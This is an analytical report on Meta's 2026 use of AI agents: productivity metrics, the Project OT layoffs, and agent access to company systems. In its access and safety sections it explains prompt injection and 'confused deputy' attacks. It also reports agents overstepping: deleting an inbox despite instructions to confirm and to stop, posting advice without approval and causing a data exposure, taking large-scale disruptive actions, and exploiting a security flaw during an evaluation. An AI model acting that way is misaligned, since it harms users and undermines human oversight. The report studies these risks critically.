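One employee built "Claudeonomics", an internal leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers by the number of tokens they used. It gave people titles such as "Token Legend" and recorded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per person. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* puts the top user's figure at 281 billion. If that also covers 30 days, it averages about 108,000 tokens a second. Nobody can read that fast, so agents must have processed nearly all of them without anyone looking. According to The Decoder, some employees left agents running for hours just to raise their numbers.

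The leaderboard went offline in April, two days after The Information reported on it. Fortune (2026) quotes a statement that the employee took it down voluntarily and that Meta had not asked them to. Meta also has an official dashboard of token use for software engineers. None of these outlets reports that a high rank improved anyone's performance rating. Neither Zuckerberg nor Bosworth made the top 250.

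Employees may respond to a ranking even if it doesn't officially count. Amazon told its staff that token use would not affect their reviews, but several employees told the Financial Times they worried that managers were watching it. Fortune (2026) connects both companies with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target.

AI use can also rise without more useful output when nobody is trying to cheat. An engineer might ask an agent for five versions of a feature and ship one, using roughly five times the tokens for the same result. An agent might split one code change into ten smaller ones, which raises the count of changes tenfold. Engineers could also meet a target for the share of code written with AI by adding code that nobody needed.

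### What Bosworth's figures show

A count of what reaches users is harder to inflate. For its August investigation, Reuters obtained such a count from an internal post by Bosworth, which *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates to early June. Code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or upgraded features had risen 36%. Meta declined to comment on the internal data, The Next Web reports. But Bosworth was overseeing Meta's AI transformation, so he had no obvious reason to understate its results.

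Suppose Meta's engineers made 1,000 of these code changes and shipped 100 features in some period of 2025. With changes up 220% and features up 36%, they would have made 3,200 changes and shipped 136 features a year later. Code changes per feature would have risen from 10 to about 24.

The two counts cover different things, so they don't show that more than half of the new code was wasted. The first covers internal platforms and infrastructure, and much of that work was never meant to reach users as a feature. Halving the time that Meta's tests take, for example, is useful work that users don't see.

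The reports also differ slightly on what the second count measures. The Next Web describes it as changes that reached users as features, while TechSpot describes it as the number of features. One feature can take dozens of changes, so the two numbers could grow at quite different rates.

Neither count measures value. The extra features might be minor menu changes, or they might include a product that millions of people use. Some benefits could also come later, since a better internal platform built in the spring might help engineers ship more in the autumn.

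The figures also do not isolate the effect of AI. Li told investors in July that Meta had added technical staff over the past year, which would tend to raise both counts, while layoffs and reassignments would tend to lower them. To estimate the effect of agents, Meta would need to compare similar teams that used them to different degrees, and it has not published such a comparison.

Even so, 36% is a large increase for one year. Meta's total headcount changed little between the autumn of 2025 and the layoffs in May, so the increase didn't come from employing many more people. Li gave a similar figure in January, when she said that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025. AI tools probably helped Meta's engineers deliver more, though major incidents also rose over the year and took up more of their time.

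The increase was much too small for the boldest plans in Project OT. A team that loses 60% of its people needs each remaining person to produce 2.5 times as much to maintain its output. If agents caused the entire 36% rise, and each person's output rose by the same amount, Meta could have maintained its output with about 26% fewer people. Some of the rise probably had other causes, so the figure is likely to be lower.

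By 19 May, internal data suggested that AI agents were not delivering the productivity gains Meta had hoped for, according to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*.

### Zuckerberg's forecast

At a staff meeting at the start of July, Zuckerberg said that the development of agents over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected." He also said that Meta's bets on its new structure had not paid off yet (Wheatley, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast*). But he expected more substantial benefits within three to six months, between early October 2026 and early January 2027. In June, he had admitted to mistakes in the reorganization (Paul and Babu, 2026, *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*).

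The forecast is hard to check because, in the published accounts, Zuckerberg didn't say what would count as a benefit. It is also unclear whether he was disappointed in the agents or in how well Meta was using them. Meta could wait for better models if the agents were the problem, but if the problem was how Meta used them, better models might just add more code to the same queues.

Zuckerberg sounded more confident with investors on 29 July, less than four weeks after the staff meeting. He said AI was helping Meta's teams develop products faster, and he expected shipping new apps to become a lot easier. Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta* (2026) notes that the company did not quantify the gains. Both statements can be true, since agents can help without improving as fast as Zuckerberg had hoped, but employees heard much more about the shortfall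 than investors did.

Li gave a more specific example on the same call, Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Meta uses agents to help improve the systems that choose which posts people see. The agents evaluate the quality of posts, spot trends and test changes. Li said the number of launches from these "ranking agents" grew in the first half of the year. Agents ought to do well at this work because Meta can try a change on some of its users and soon see whether they respond. Li didn't say how many launches there were or how much they improved the apps.

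The third-quarter results, published on 21 October, fall within Zuckerberg's window. In the results announcement, he says Meta is "seeing velocity across the board" (Meta, 2026). Revenue rose 26% from a year earlier to $64.6 billion, while the number of employees fell 15%. Quarterly revenue per employee therefore rose about 48%, from roughly $650,000 to $970,000.

That is weak evidence about the effect of agents. Revenue had grown slightly faster in the second quarter, at 28%, when most of the people laid off in May still counted as employees. Layoffs raise revenue per employee as soon as people leave the payroll, but the loss of any features they would have built is felt later. Nearly all of Meta's revenue also comes from advertising, and Meta uses AI to choose and improve ads, which can increase revenue even if its employees work exactly as they did before.

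Costs rose faster than revenue. Total expenses were up 68%, according to Veiga, or about 36% without the charge for Meta's settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that capital spending reached $34.9 billion, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and that free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion. Much of this money pays for data centers and models that serve Meta's users, so it would be unfair to weigh all of it against the gains from employees' agents. Meta doesn't publish the cost of those agents separately.

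Meta launched important products in the second half of the year. Muse came out in the third quarter, and Muse Wonder, which Meta calls its first frontier model, followed in October. These launches show that a smaller Meta can still deliver ambitious products, but not how many people each one took, and Muse Wonder came from a lab that had hired scarce experts at great expense. The engineering blog post about Forum, also from October, describes one app that Meta chose to publicize, so the app is unlikely to be typical.

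Meta does not appear to have updated either of Bosworth's figures by early December. On the July call, Li did not repeat her estimate of output per engineer. The fourth-quarter results, which Meta usually presents in late January, will be the first to cover nearly all of the period in Zuckerberg's forecast. If agents have brought the benefits he expected, those results would be an obvious occasion to publish a new number.

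### Evidence from other software developers

For some time, the best-known experiment on AI and programming suggested that AI tools slowed developers down. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, ran it in early 2025 and published it as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

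Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and it described the results in February 2026. Developers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. Many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than measured.

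Agents have improved enormously since early 2025, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. But the developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant to Zuckerberg's claim that one or two people were building in a week what once took dozens of people months. His claim appears to rest on cases he had seen, and people can misjudge how fast work gets done even when the work is their own.

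The strongest recent evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) describes figures from a securities filing that Anthropic made in October. According to the filing, which includes the 90% share, engineers each contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures measure activity, as does Meta's 220%, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to publicize them because it sells Claude to programmers.

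METR looked at results instead. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

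Anthropic's engineers were producing 45 times as much code while its models were improving about twice as fast. The two figures use different starting points, and progress in AI also depends on things other than code, such as the supply of chips. But the pattern is similar to Meta's, where the amount of code grew far more than the results it was meant to produce. Anthropic's experience suggests that AI can still be useful despite such a gap, since doubling the pace of research is a remarkable result.

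These benefits are also easier to get at Anthropic. It has about a twentieth of Meta's workforce, according to Gergely, and its staff build the models they work with. Many of its experiments produce a score that shows whether a new method works. Meta can measure whether people click on a new button, but it may need months to learn whether they want a separate app for Facebook groups.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) offer a broader explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Writing code that passes a test is a checkable task, while deciding what Meta should build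 next is open-ended.

This explanation fits Meta well, but it would be hard to refute by comparing Meta with Anthropic, because its supporters could attribute small gains at Meta to too little organizational change and large gains at Anthropic to an organization that already suited AI. A better test would be to give the same agents to similar companies and see whether those that changed how they work gained more.

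### Why features rose so much less than code

The agents may not have been good enough yet. Bosworth's comparison goes back to mid-2025, and agents have become much more capable since then. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is doubtful. But if the trend is roughly right, much of the improvement came too late to affect what Bosworth reported in early June.

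Anthropic's estimate also complicates Zuckerberg's explanation. He was disappointed by the progress of agents between about March and June, but Anthropic says its own agents took on far more work during a period that includes those months. Many of Meta's engineers could use Claude Code as well as Meta's own models until Meta restricted access in June. Anthropic may have been using better models internally than it sold to Meta, but it seems at least as likely that Meta was slow to benefit from the agents it had.

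Incentives are another possible cause. If employees think their reviews depend on using AI, some will submit changes that add little, and the 220% will exaggerate how much useful code they wrote. Employees did inflate their token counts, but that is weaker evidence of padded code changes than it seems, because an agent left running overnight doesn't add a change unless somebody submits its work. Incentives could explain why the first figure is so high, but not why the second didn't rise further.

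The reorganization could have held features back. Gergely says infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to data labelling around the time of the layoffs. TechSpot reports that some engineering units had shrunk by as much as 30% by the end of May. People who take over an unfamiliar system need time before they can safely add to it, even if an agent writes the code quickly.

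The timing makes the reorganization a poor explanation for the June figures, though. Meta laid people off on 20 May, about two weeks before Bosworth's post, and had created the applied AI unit in March. Unless Bosworth compared only the latest few weeks with the same weeks of 2025, most of the period his figures cover came before the disruption. The reorganization is more likely to have affected what Meta delivered in the second half of the year, and could be one reason for any error in Zuckerberg's forecast.

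The most convincing explanation is that writing code is only one part of delivering a feature. Somebody also has to decide what to build, design it, review the code, test it, check it for privacy problems and release it. If agents speed up only the coding, the total gain is limited. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after a rule about how much faster a computer runs when only part of its work speeds up.

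Suppose coding makes up a share *s* of the work on a feature, and agents make it 3.2 times as fast. With the same total hours, the team's output of features is multiplied by:

1 / (1 − *s* + *s* / 3.2)

| Coding's share of the work | Features when coding is 3.2 times as fast | Features when coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.16 times | 1.25 times |
| 40% | 1.38 times | 1.67 times |
| 60% | 1.70 times | 2.50 times |
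| 80% | 2.22 times | 5.00 times |

If coding was about 40% of the work, Meta would have seen nearly the increase that Bosworth reported, even if all the new code was useful. The calculation doesn't prove that the share was 40%, because it treats a count of changes as a measure of speed and applies a figure about internal platforms to the whole company. But it shows that when a company speeds up only coding, one should expect code to increase much more than features.

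It may even be too generous, because more code can slow the other steps. If engineers submit three times as many changes and each one needs the same amount of review, reviewers have three times as much to read. Meta could check this by measuring how long changes wait for approval and how many finished features are waiting for a product decision. Some of the delay may be deliberate. Meijer, the former Meta engineering director, doubts that users could absorb ten times as many features, so a sensible product manager would turn many of them down.

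Better models would help most if they could take over more of these steps. Saba's goal for the applied AI unit was for agents to build, test and ship products while people monitored them. That would raise the share of work that agents speed up from perhaps 40% to 80% or more. Meta would then rely on agents to catch mistakes that human reviewers now catch, in a year when major incidents were already rising.

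## Can agents safely have access to a company's files and systems?

An agent can only help with work it can access. To find out why a launch has slipped, Zuckerberg's agent would need to open the project plan, the chat threads around it and perhaps the code. My Claw reads its user's chat logs and work files for a similar reason. Giving an agent access to everything lets it search for an answer when nobody knows which file holds it, but also increases the damage it can do when something goes wrong.

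An agent can make a mistake or be manipulated by an outsider. Language models do not reliably separate the text they should read from the instructions they should follow, so a sentence in a stranger's email may change what an agent does. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is most dangerous when an agent can both read private files and send messages, because the agent could pass the files on.

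### Reading, writing and acting for someone

An agent with read access can open files but not change them. It can do harm by giving a wrong answer or revealing something the person asking shouldn't know. With write access, it can also edit a plan, change code or delete a message. Many systems keep earlier versions, so people can often undo a bad edit if they notice it in time.

An agent acting for someone does things that others will treat as that person's own actions, such as accepting a meeting, approving an expense or telling a colleague that a date is firm. These actions can be hard to undo because others may already have relied on them.

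A company also has to decide whose permissions the agent uses. An agent with its user's permissions can open only what the user can, so an engineer can't use it to look at the payroll. But most people can open far more files than they ever do, and an agent can search all of them in minutes. In June 2026 Meta suspended its employee-tracking programme after a lapse exposed keystrokes, conversations and performance data to all staff, according to the OECD's *Meta Pauses AI Employee Monitoring Program After Internal Data Leak* (2026). There is no suggestion that an agent caused the lapse, but one with an ordinary employee's permissions could presumably have read the data while it was exposed.

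The alternative is to give the agent its own account, which administrators can limit to one project's documents. The company's logs then record the agent's actions separately from its user's. This works less well when one agent serves many people. The agent needs enough access to serve all of them, so people may be able to use it to get information they couldn't access themselves. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into misusing its authority. A common remedy is for the agent to keep its own account but handle each request using only the permissions of the person who made it.

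Meta has not published which arrangement My Claw or the CEO agent uses.

### A question to a colleague's agent

A designer wants to know whether she can rely on a partner team for a project in the autumn. She asks a director's agent, which has the director's permissions and can therefore read a confidential plan to close that team in September. The designer does not have permission to open the plan.

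The agent searches the director's files, finds the plan and tells the designer she should look for another team, because this one may have no capacity after September. The reply doesn't quote the plan or mention it, so a filter that looked for copied passages would let it through, but the designer can easily guess what the plan says.

Before it answers, the agent should check who is asking, whether that person may open every document it has used, and who else will see the reply. The last check is easy to forget in a group chat or forum, where the answer must be suitable for everyone who can read it. If the person asking or another reader isn't allowed to see one of the documents, removing the sensitive sentence isn't enough, because the advice itself is based on that document.

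Applying the permissions before the search is safer, because the agent then looks only at documents that both the director and the designer may open. But the agent might find the partner team's schedule and reply that the team is free in October, which would be accurate according to the schedule but terrible advice.

The agent could pass the question to the director instead. This protects the plan but brings back the wait that the agent was supposed to remove. The agent also couldn't explain why it was passing the question on, since "I can't discuss that team's future" would reveal almost as much as the summary did.

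Memory adds another risk, because if the agent summarized the plan for the director yesterday and kept notes, it can disclose the plan today without opening it again. To prevent this, the agent could answer each colleague in a new session that excludes the director's earlier conversations.

With these precautions, the director's agent can find only what the designer's own agent could. It would still be useful for passing on facts the director has decided to share, such as when he is free or which of two dates he prefers, but that is much less than agents settling a company's business among themselves.

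### The accidents of February and March

Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her email in February 2026. She had instructed it to "Confirm before acting", but then watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox, she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). The agent also ignored her instructions to stop, according to Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*.

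Yue thought the size of her inbox might have caused the problem, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task reaches that limit, the agent compresses the earlier material and may lose an instruction. Yue had also tried to remove any instructions to be proactive, but wasn't sure she had found them all.

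This was a personal experiment, so it isn't evidence about Meta's internal tools, but it illustrates a general weakness of relying on an agent's instructions as a safeguard. "Confirm before acting" was only a sentence in those instructions. If the mail program had required a click from Yue before deleting anything, the emails would have been safe even if the agent lost that instruction.

The accident in March involved one of Meta's own tools. According to The Information, which saw an internal incident report, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyze the question, and the agent posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval. The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which exposed a large amount of company and user data to Meta engineers for two hours (Down, 2026, *Meta AI agent’s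 instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees*). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The published accounts compare the agent to OpenClaw but don't name it, so it's unclear whether it was My Claw.

Meta confirmed the exposure and said that nobody had mishandled user data. Its spokesperson pointed out that a human could also give bad advice, that a notice identified the agent as a bot, and that the agent had only answered a question. This defence is partly fair, because a person made the harmful change. But the agent had posted on its user's behalf without permission, which an approval step should prevent. One employee could apparently also expose that much data without anyone else's approval, which would be a weakness even in a company without agents.

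Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted by Down, thinks agents make a kind of mistake that people usually don't. An engineer who has spent two years at a company knows which systems affect customers and what tends to break at night. An agent has this information only if somebody has put it in the prompt or the training data, so it can give advice that solves the technical problem but exposes data elsewhere.

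### The Instagram support assistant

The best-known incident involved Meta's AI-assisted tool for customers who were locked out of their Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, says the system failed to check whether the email address a person gave belonged to the account. As a result, strangers could get password reset links for other people's accounts, and could log in if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication.

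The attack began around 17 April, according to a notice in Maine described by this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, and Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May. The public learned of the attack in June, which some press accounts give as the date of the attack itself. Meta notified at least 20,225 people. About 34,000 accounts were affected, of which 20,000 were breached, according to internal documents described by Isaac and Tan (2026) in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*. One of them was the Obama White House's dormant account.

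Meta says the AI tool worked as intended and the bug was in a separate piece of code. In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Gergely, 2026), unnamed Meta engineers instead blame code that AI had both written and reviewed, along with heavy staff losses on the security teams. Both accounts could be true, since AI may have written the faulty code. Meta had published no detailed analysis of the failure by mid-June.

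In either case, the assistant was a confused deputy. It could start a password reset for accounts that didn't belong to the person asking, and the check that should have prevented this didn't work. A language model shouldn't decide who owns an account, so Meta is right that the fault lay in the surrounding software. But safe access for agents depends on that software, whether the agent serves customers or employees.

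The tool also had benefits, according to Meta, which told Isaac and Tan that its support agents helped raise the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts last year by 30%. Without knowing how many accounts people recovered, we can't tell whether the agents rescued more accounts than the attackers took.

### What the incident figures measure

Reuters found a broader problem in Meta's internal records. According to The Next Web's account of the investigation, infrastructure teams had noticed warning signs about reliability as early as March. In April, an internal post warned that unchecked agents were carrying out "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Major incidents, which include outages, suspected data leaks and other technical and security failures, rose 40% in a year, and the time spent dealing with them rose 70%. Meta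 declined to comment on the internal data.

The April post is good evidence that agents caused some of the trouble, though the published accounts include no examples. Its wording suggests a problem of scale. An employee who deletes the wrong files one at a time will probably notice after a few, while an agent may delete thousands before anyone does.

It is much less clear how many of the incidents agents caused. *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工* (Tina, 2026) attributes the whole 40% increase to agents' destructive actions. Politis, summarizing the same Reuters investigation, reports the increase but gives no cause. The totals cover all major incidents, including those that involved no agents.

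One competing explanation is that Meta was changing far more code. Code changes to its internal platforms rose 220% over the year, so if the two figures cover similar periods and systems, the number of incidents per code change fell by more than half:

1.40 / 3.20 ≈ 0.44

By this measure, Meta's engineering became safer. But measured against the changes that reached users as features, which rose only 36%, incidents stayed about level:

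1.40 / 1.36 ≈ 1.03

Agents could therefore have raised the total without being more careless than people, simply by producing more changes that could fail.

Staff losses are another possible cause. In *Slow down to speed up*, Gergely (2026) reports that several infrastructure engineers said 30% to 50% of their teams had moved to work on AI training data, and that some key services had no on-call cover. The incident figures offer some support for this. If incidents rose 40% and the time spent on them rose 70%, each one took about 21% more time on average, as one would expect when the people who know a system have left. But the incidents could also have become more serious.

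But most of the reassignments began in late April, and the layoffs followed on 20 May, so they can't explain the warnings in March and probably don't explain the April post either. Most likely, agents and a large volume of new code were already causing problems, and Meta then made them worse by removing people who could have fixed them. Meta could check this from its incident reports by recording whether a person or an agent made the change that caused each incident, and whether anyone had reviewed that change.

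### How well the safeguards work

People who want companies to use agents don't usually argue for unlimited access. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by Tina, recommends proving that an agent's actions are reliable before widening its permissions, and removing human controls only once those wider permissions have proved safe. He thinks Meta's mistake was planning around abilities that agents didn't have yet. Tarek Nseir, a consultant quoted by Down, similarly says that no company would let a junior intern near its most critical HR data.

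Narrow permissions are probably the best protection, because they work even when the model makes a mistake, but they also limit what the agent can do. An agent that can't delete emails can't tidy an inbox, which may be the job it was meant to do. A compromise is often possible, such as letting the agent move emails to a folder that the mail program empties after 30 days. Limiting how many files an agent can change in an hour would also help with the large-scale actions that the April post described.

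Human approval makes sense for actions that nobody can undo, but it would be impractical for every action. If 10,000 employees each have an agent that takes 200 actions a day, and one action in a million does serious damage, the company will average two such accidents a day. Approving every action, at 30 seconds each, would take each employee an hour and 40 minutes a day. If only 10 of the 200 are irreversible, approving those would take five minutes.

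The danger is that people approve things without reading them, or stop being asked. Gergely cites data from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, showing a big jump from about February 2026 in AI-written changes that developers accepted without human review. The average set of changes submitted for review also tripled in size over 18 months. These figures cover programmers in general and may include many trivial edits, but they suggest that review tends to weaken as agents produce more. Uber has built a tool that picks out the important changes so that its engineers can spend their time on them.

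The March accident shows another limit of relying on people. An employee had to act on the agent's advice before any data was exposed, and did so despite a notice that the advice came from a bot. Landymore reports that Amazon promised more oversight of AI-assisted code changes after its own outages, but gives no results.

Logs can shorten an accident and help engineers find its cause, but they don't prevent it. A person or program has to examine them. The Instagram abuse went on for about six weeks before Meta discovered it. Detailed logs also need protection because they can contain the same private information as the files.

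As models improve, companies have reason to test agents' permissions more thoroughly rather than relax them, because a more capable agent may find a route that administrators didn't know was open. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited another company's security flaw during an evaluation (Maundrill, 2026, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*). This risk remains even though agents have improved a great deal since the spring and better models should make fewer mistakes.

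Meta says that on the day it identified the attack, it disabled the Instagram tool and cancelled the reset links the tool had issued. It also made affected users pass a security check. It promised to fix the faulty check before relaunching the tool, and to review similar systems on its other platforms. Internal documents seen by Isaac and Tan show that Meta paused one experiment but otherwise left its AI support products running.

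Meta also restored some of the staff who protect its systems. Gergely reports that several infrastructure and security teams in Britain learned they would not lose engineers after all. Meta later let some reassigned engineers return to their old teams. It doesn't appear to have announced any new limits on employees' agents since the March exposure, or published any test of the existing limits.

The CEO agent, as the Journal described it, should be easier to make safe than My Claw. It finds answers, so it doesn't need to be able to change files or send messages, and it serves one person, so it doesn't have to work out what a colleague is allowed to know. But if it has Zuckerberg's permissions, it can probably open more of Meta's files than almost any other agent in the company, and an attacker who took control of it could read them too.

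## Were the agents meant to help employees or replace them?

Zuckerberg's CEO agent was supposed to bring him answers that he would otherwise have got through layers of staff, so the tool that helped him could also make some of those staff unnecessary. The same is true of other agents at Meta. If agents let four engineers do the work of 10, Meta can keep all 10 and build more, or keep four and build the same amount. The software is the same either way, so Meta's plans, its statements and what it did with its workforce in 2026 are better evidence of its intentions than what the agents can do.

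Most of what is known about the plans comes from Katie Paul's investigation, which Reuters published on 26 August. According to The Next Web, Paul drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, as well as interviews with more than 20 people who knew the company.

### Project OT from January to May

Zuckerberg and his top executives came up with Project OT in January, during an annual retreat at his compound in Hawaii. They wanted AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, while smaller, "talent-dense" groups of people supervised it. This account comes from *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, which bases it on one planning document and three people familiar with the project. Arise TV quotes another document from the project: "AI-ready tools and agents interact, workflows are automated, new builds are AI-first."

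Two of the three people said executives had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Some employees would move to new units, and Meta would lay off others in May and November. It would also close open positions and push out people it considered poor performers. One human-resources executive projected cuts at least as large as those of three years earlier, when Meta cut about 25% of its staff. A quarter of its workforce at the start of 2026 would have been nearly 20,000 people.

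Arise TV reports that the human-resources department also had an initiative to identify "Irreplaceable Talent". Employers often list the people they most want to keep before a big reorganization.

Employees learned about the plan in pieces. In March Reuters reported that Meta was considering laying off 20% or more of its staff, and Meta called the report "speculative". That description is hard to defend if executives had been working on the plan since January, although they may not have settled on a number. Politis reports that executives gave senior managers talking points on how AI would make employees' roles "evolve". In April Reuters reported that Meta planned a first cut of 10% on 20 May and further cuts later in the year.

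On 23 April Meta confirmed the May layoffs in a memo to staff. It would cut about 8,000 jobs and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled, Bloomberg reported in *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026). OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) quotes Janelle Gale, the head of people, as writing that the news "puts everyone in an uneasy state" but that confirming it then was the best path "given the circumstances", by which she presumably meant the leaks.

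### The revolt

The layoff reports coincided with Meta's decision to record US employees' keystrokes and mouse movements. By 19 May, more than 1,000 employees had signed the petition against the tracking, as Paul reported in *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026). Others openly criticized executives for dismissing their privacy concerns and for waiting over a month to say anything about the layoffs that Reuters had revealed in March. Many people replied to executives' posts on Workplace, Meta's internal network, with pictures of elephants to show that the layoffs were the elephant in the room.

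Favourable sentiment in Meta's internal Pulse survey fell from 74% to 55%. In June Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told staff that morale was "probably one of the worst it's ever been". Weisberger (2026) reports in *Meta lays off thousands, monitors workers, increases the snack budget* that employees described being "drafted" into AI training work, and that Meta responded partly with bigger budgets for snacks, travel and events.

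We can't tell from the survey how much of the fall was due to AI, because losing a tenth of their colleagues would upset employees at any company, even one with no agents. The revolt also doesn't show what Meta intended, since employees could have misread its plans. But the rumours of much bigger cuts that went around in the spring did match what executives were considering.

### The night of 19 May

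Just before the layoffs, a Reuters story republished by NDTV still reported that more cuts would follow later in the year. On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November layoffs. Meta laid off about 8,000 people the next day and moved about 7,000 others into AI roles the same week. Together these were about 19% of its staff, which is consistent with the roughly 20% that *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'* (Sinkewicz, 2026) gives for the whole overhaul.

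Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed course. Politis's summary of the investigation says in its introduction that the backlash and disappointing results led him to abandon the second wave, but ends by noting that Reuters could not determine the reason. By 19 May, employees were in revolt, Meta's data suggested that agents were falling short, and some investors were asking what the company's AI spending had achieved. Any or all of these could have changed his mind.

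Another possibility is that Zuckerberg cancelled the second wave mainly so he could tell the people he wanted to keep that the layoffs were over. A company that lays off 10% of its staff in May and may lay off more in November gives everyone else six months to look for another job. Gergely argues that the best employees are usually the first to leave in these conditions.

Why Zuckerberg stopped affects whether the plan could return. If he stopped because the agents were too weak, he could try again once they improved, and agents have improved a great deal since May. If he stopped because of the revolt, he would have to expect another one. If he had decided that Meta needed those people however good its agents became, the plan would be finished. His remarks in July fit the first explanation best, because he told staff that agents were developing more slowly than he had expected and that the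 benefits were still coming. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* sensibly says that he abandoned the second wave "or at least paused" it.

### Meta's account of the plan

Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and had two waves. It described the project as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people into priority areas, such as producing training data for its AI models. It said the 60% figure came from scenarios for certain teams and that several major units were not part of the exercise, but it declined to name the units that were. The scenarios always included the option of moving people to other work instead of laying them off. Meta also said it never intended to cut 60% of the whole company, and that its leaders dropped the second wave before working out how many people would lose their jobs.

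Much of this is compatible with what Reuters reported, because Reuters did not claim that Meta planned to cut 60% of all its staff. The effect on the whole company would have depended on how many teams were involved and how many people Meta moved elsewhere. If the affected teams made up a third of the company, cutting them by 60% would have removed 20% of Meta's staff from their jobs. If Meta had then found other work for nearly half of those people, as it did in May, it would have laid off about 11% of its staff.

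Gergely suspects that Meta was planning to lay off 30% to 40% of the company. If Meta cut the affected teams by 60%, reaching even 30% would require those teams to contain half its staff, and Meta would have had to lay off everyone it removed from them. Gergely's estimate seems too high, given that Meta excluded several major units and redeployed thousands of people. The human-resources executive's projection of 25% or more is better evidence, but it was one person's estimate.

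Project OT was a serious plan. Meta had set dates for both waves and carried out the first on schedule, though it is also right that companies plan for many things they never do. Meta's statements don't contradict the most important claim in Paul's report, that executives expected agents to take over much of the work of the people who left. Arise TV reports that Meta declined to make Zuckerberg available for comment.

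### What the reassignments and the tracking show

Being moved to a new job is much better for an employee than being laid off, but the old team loses a worker either way. A team of 10 that loses three people to layoffs and three to AI training has four left, a 60% reduction. Redeployment therefore doesn't disprove the charge that Meta expected agents to do these people's old jobs.

The new work, much of it writing coding problems, did not look like a long-term career for most of them. In June Zuckerberg said that management was focused on finding new roles for the people it had reassigned to train AI, according to Prokerala's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026). Some engineers returned to their previous teams. Meta's claim that it was redeploying people will look much stronger if most of the others also end up in permanent jobs, but the company has not published a figure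 for how many have.

The tracking programme is harder to interpret than many employees thought. Meta needs recordings of people filling in forms whether it is building an agent that fills in an expense form for an employee or one that does the whole job of an employee who fills in forms all day. It may not have had to choose between these purposes when it started collecting the data.

Meta paused the programme in June, after it had exposed employees' data to the rest of the company. The pause is weak evidence that Meta changed its mind about the agents' purpose, because it had a security problem to fix whatever that purpose was. It isn't clear whether the tracking has resumed.

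### The lawsuit over medical leave

Twenty-six employees have sued Meta, saying that its AI systems targeted workers on medical leave for the layoffs, The Next Web reports. Their complaint is about the use of AI to choose who is laid off, rather than to do the work afterwards.

Meta told Reuters that people, not AI, decide ratings and promotions, but the statement didn't cover layoffs. Under the company's "AI-Native Playbook", human-resources staff and "AI systems" would support the heads of large units. Meta declined to explain what it meant by "AI systems".

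Software could disadvantage people on leave without anyone intending it. Suppose a program ranks engineers by how many code changes they made in the past six months. Someone who was on sick leave for three of those months will have made about half as many as an equally good colleague, and a manager who sees only the ranking may mistake them for a poor performer. A manager who knows about the leave can allow for it, but one with 50 direct reports might not remember. The published accounts don't establish that Meta used a ranking like this.

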